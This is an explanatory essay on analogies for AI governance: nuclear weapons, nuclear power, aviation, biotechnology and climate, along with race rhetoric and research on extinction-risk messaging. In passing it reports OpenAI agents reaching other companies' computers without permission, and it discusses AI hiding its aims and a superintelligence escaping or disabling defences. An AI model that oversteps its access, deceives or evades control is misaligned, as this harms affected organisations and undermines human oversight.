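An AI company's chief executive is also easier to overrule than a president. The Trump administration's export controls kept two of Anthropic's models out of use for several weeks, whereas no other American official can veto a president's order to launch. In the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, as it was with nuclear weapons. This makes sense for a privately owned technology, because a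 government that can't control its own companies can promise little in a treaty.

### Nuclear power instead of nuclear weapons

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer the fullest alternative to the bomb comparison in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that AI will spread through society gradually and that people will stay in control of it. They leave military AI aside. For accidents with other kinds of AI, they think the right comparison is with nuclear power. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not unsafe power stations, because a country that built them would suffer most of the damage itself. Fear of accidents caused a public backlash that held the industry back.

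The 1986 Chernobyl disaster complicates this argument because it spread radioactive material over much of Europe, but most of the harm fell on the Soviet Union. Faulty software in one country's hospitals would also do most of its harm in that country, but an AI that could copy itself onto computers abroad would not stay local.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that races between companies are an old problem with known remedies. Steamboat owners, mining companies and meatpackers once neglected safety to compete, until regulation made them pay for accidents. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo did well, while Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. With social media, however, it is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm, and regulators were slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social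 media.

They describe catastrophic misalignment, their term for the danger from unfriendly AI, as a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research might settle the matter. In early 2025, for instance, astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements soon ruled out a collision. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because observation now cannot reveal whether it will happen.

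In their view, an AI that took orders too literally would fail long before anyone gave it real power. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might steal them or ignore traffic laws, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it. An AI that hid its aims would be a harder problem, but engineers can examine its inner workings and use other AI systems to help detect deception.

A speculative risk can still be worth acting on. Astronomers kept watching the asteroid because a 2 per cent risk was high. Since the essay appeared, OpenAI's agents have reached other companies' computers without permission, which weakens its claim that a system must prove itself in minor tasks first. But OpenAI found the problem and paused training, roughly as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Their argument depends on tests that show how an AI will behave later, and METR's reviewers are not confident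 that current tests do.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject a policy of nonproliferation, which would keep powerful AI in a few hands through export controls, licences or bans on open models. They think that too many people already know how to build capable AI, and that falling costs will make such limits harder to enforce. One leaked model could also defeat the policy. If everyone relied on a few approved models, a single flaw could affect them all, much as computer worms once spread through Microsoft Windows.

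They prefer resilience, a society's capacity to keep working after a shock. A model has no way to distinguish a salesman from a fraudster when either requests a persuasive email, so a filter on the recipient's computer is the better defence. Similarly, they would guard against biological attacks by restricting dangerous materials and screening purchases.

Many of Narayanan and Kapoor's proposals, such as early-warning systems, reports of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers, would help whether or not superintelligence is dangerous. Some of the existential-risk institutes have campaigned for the same things. The two sides disagree about open models. Narayanan and Kapoor want powerful AI to be widely available to defenders, but admit that this could make a superintelligence harder to control. Limiting AI to a few companies might help contain a superintelligence, but would concentrate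 power and weaken defences if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

Resilience also depends on somebody surviving the shock. It is a good strategy against fraud, theft and even a bad epidemic, but it offers much less against an AI that could disable the defences or kill everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that such an AI is speculative. The choice between resilience and nonproliferation therefore depends largely on how likely someone thinks a superintelligence is to escape, which can't be estimated by comparing AI with the bomb or a power station.

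*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a follow-up essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, again calls nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. The education researcher Stephen Downes summarises the essay's three objections to extraordinary measures: they restrict people because of harms that have not happened, they limit the freedom of people not directly responsible for the harm, and they bypass normal government processes. The essay acknowledges that resilience requires many more organisations to act and that governments have been reluctant to pay for it, but warns that governments that don't invest in resilience may be forced into nonproliferation anyway.

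### Does talk of extinction hide present harms?

In June 2023, soon after the statement on extinction risk, the journal *Nature* published an editorial urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Huw Price quotes it as an example of how critics try to push the subject aside. The present risks these critics usually have in mind are biased decisions, false information, fake pornography and lost jobs. In Britain, a House of Lords committee also thought fears for human existence were exaggerated and warned ministers not to let them distract from more immediate dangers.

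*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes a harsher version of the criticism. It argues that when wealthy people in rich countries treat extinction as the most important risk, they encourage investment in AI at the expense of poorer countries. It says they also give more weight to future suffering than to the harm technology is already doing to people, such as the targets of political misinformation in Kenya.

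*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether warnings of catastrophe make people care less about present harms. The researchers ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people (9,300 American and 1,500 British). Some participants read five headlines, each with a short summary, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed more in content than in tone.

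Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how serious it would be. The table shows how much the headlines about catastrophe changed the average answer compared with the control group. The earlier results come from 3,000 people in February or May, and the later ones from a new group of 4,800 in June.

| Rating | Earlier survey | June survey |
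|---|---|---|
| AI could cause an existential catastrophe (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI could cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant |
| How serious immediate harms would be (1 to 10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |
| How likely immediate harms are (1 to 10) | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |

"Not significant" here means the difference could easily be due to chance once the researchers allowed for the number of things they had tested. The only sign of distraction, a fall of 0.42 points in the May survey, disappeared in the larger survey a month later. People in every group also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. At least in the short term, reading about extinction made people more worried about it without making them clearly less worried about anything else.

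The experiments have limits. Participants came from a paid online panel and read only five headlines, which is not like reading the news for years. The control group read nothing, so part of any change might come from reading about AI at all. More importantly, critics often worry about institutions. Even if voters can worry about two things at once, a minister has limited time and a research fund has limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the findings leave open what happens to political agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

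There is some evidence that the talk of extinction did not stop lawmakers from addressing ordinary AI. Narayanan and Kapoor count about 700 AI bills in American state legislatures in 2024, the year after the statement, and dozens became law. Legislators might have passed more without that talk.

### Does it flatter the companies?

A company that compares its product with the bomb is also saying the product is extraordinarily powerful. Critics think this attracts investors and gives company leaders a larger role in the debate. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) separates this charge into steps and doubts each one. For the charge to hold, talk of extinction would have to cause the investment, and the investment would have to draw effort away from present harms. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the money, and the rapid development that followed made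 more people afraid. Companies also have reasons to deal with immediate harms, which can damage their brands.

This weakens the charge but doesn't refute it. An executive can sincerely believe that AI is dangerous and still enjoy the publicity, and investment can have several causes. But comparing a product with a weapon also invites governments to treat it as one, and few companies would want export controls to take their best model off the market.

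### Can talk of a Manhattan Project start a race?

American officials now use the Manhattan Project as encouragement. Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* quotes a post on X in which the Department of Energy called AI "the next Manhattan Project" and promised that the United States would win. An opinion piece in Common Dreams, a progressive news site, replied that people must give up the illusion that outpacing rivals will keep them safe.

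The name "Manhattan Project" could matter because the original was a secret effort to build a decisive weapon, and it succeeded. A Chinese official who hears that the United States has started another one has good reason to recommend a Chinese equivalent, which Americans would then cite as proof that they had been right to hurry. In 2018 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, both then at Cambridge, warned that the language of a race could do harm even if nobody was yet racing. The scientists who raced against a German bomb project that barely existed show how much harm a mistaken belief in a race can do.

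The best reply is that companies in both countries would compete even without the political slogans, because better AI makes money. The slogans also have not led to the project they describe, since even President Trump's Genesis Mission does not aim at superintelligence. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor saw no clear sign that talk of an arms race had slowed regulation in either country.

Commercial competition is easier to regulate than a contest for national survival. A government can tell a company to wait 90 days, but that is harder to do after telling voters that the country is in a second Manhattan Project. Even people who take a different lesson from the history tend to describe AI as a race. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America’s Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) argues that the project's real lessons were about talent and steady research funding. That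 is sensible advice for any country, but the title still presents AI as a race that China is winning.

Hoes and Gilardi did not test comparisons with nuclear weapons or an arms race, so their results cannot show whether such language makes people more willing to accept a treaty or more eager to win the race. In any case, a survey of the public would be weak evidence of how officials in Beijing react to an American speech.

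### What researchers use it for

Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University in Sweden, defends the comparison in her 2025 review of 43 studies. She searched academic databases and the web for English-language articles and reports, and followed up their references. She included studies that were mainly about the risks or governance of AI and explicitly drew on nuclear history, theory or institutions, but left out those that didn't examine a nuclear case in enough depth or made no recommendations.

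She sorts the studies into four problem areas:

1. how people first tried to control a new and powerful technology;
2. rivalry and security between countries;
3. international institutions and agreements;
4. safety rules within one country.

Research on domestic safety is the newest area and probably the most practical. It mostly concerns nuclear power, which brings it close to Narayanan and Kapoor's view. One proposal would require AI developers to show that certain risks are below a fixed limit before they go ahead, as nuclear operators must. Another would copy nuclear liability law, which typically makes the operator responsible for an accident, caps its liability, and requires insurance or a government guarantee.

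Hatz's main finding is that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. The comparison gives researchers concepts, such as deterrence, that help them describe a rivalry and say exactly how AI changes it, as well as cautionary examples, such as the failure of the Baruch Plan. It also makes people willing to discuss more options, because an international monopoly over AI sounds less absurd once they know that the United States proposed one for atomic energy.

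Jeffrey Ding examined American attempts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. He found that complex technology was harder to share, because experts had to work together closely and each side risked revealing secrets. A government that wants to help a rival make its AI safer could face the same problem, although software and warheads have little else in common.

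This answers critics who think that any large difference makes the comparison worthless. It is a weaker answer to those who object to copying nuclear institutions. Hatz agrees with them that simply copying these institutions is often a mistake, so the two sides disagree less on this point than the titles of their papers suggest. Many of the studies she reviews reach the same conclusion about the IAEA.

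She mainly defends scholarly use of the comparison. A researcher who studies the Baruch Plan learns why it failed, but a politician who calls for a new Manhattan Project usually leaves out the spies, the fact that Germany had no bomb, and the arms race that followed. Widening the range of options can also add worse ones. The nuclear precedent has made it easier to discuss international control, but also crash programmes and air strikes on data centres.

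Hatz's selection criteria also limit what her studies can prove. She included only studies that draw lessons from a nuclear case, so most of the researchers expected to find some. The 43 studies show several ways the comparison can help, but not how often it misleads. Hatz concludes that scholars should keep examining the analogy because policymakers already use it, which is a good reason to study it but does not justify a minister using it in a speech.

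### Aviation, biotechnology and climate

Researchers have proposed several other models for governing AI, each suited to a different part of the problem.

| Model | What it has in common with AI | What it suggests | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Private companies make complex machines that the public must be able to trust | Safety certificates, investigation of accidents, shared international standards | A plane crash kills hundreds of people at most, so the industry can learn from it |
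| Biotechnology | A small group can make something that copies itself and spreads | Laboratory safety rules, screening of orders, a ban on weapons | A virus cannot plan or hide its aims |
| Climate change | Profitable activities may cause worldwide harm | An international panel of scientists to assess the evidence | The damage is mostly gradual, and scientists can measure it |

Biotechnology matches the institutes' central fear better than the bomb does, because an escaped pathogen threatens its makers along with everybody else. But the field's main treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, is not an encouraging precedent. It has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union joined it while secretly building an enormous biological weapons programme.

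Many of the proposals Hatz reviews combine several of these models, and some researchers expect a patchwork of overlapping bodies to govern AI. The UN's new scientific panel already resembles the climate panel, and audits of AI companies have something in common with aviation safety. Neither model helps much when a powerful country secretly breaks an agreement, which is the problem nuclear negotiators have studied longest.
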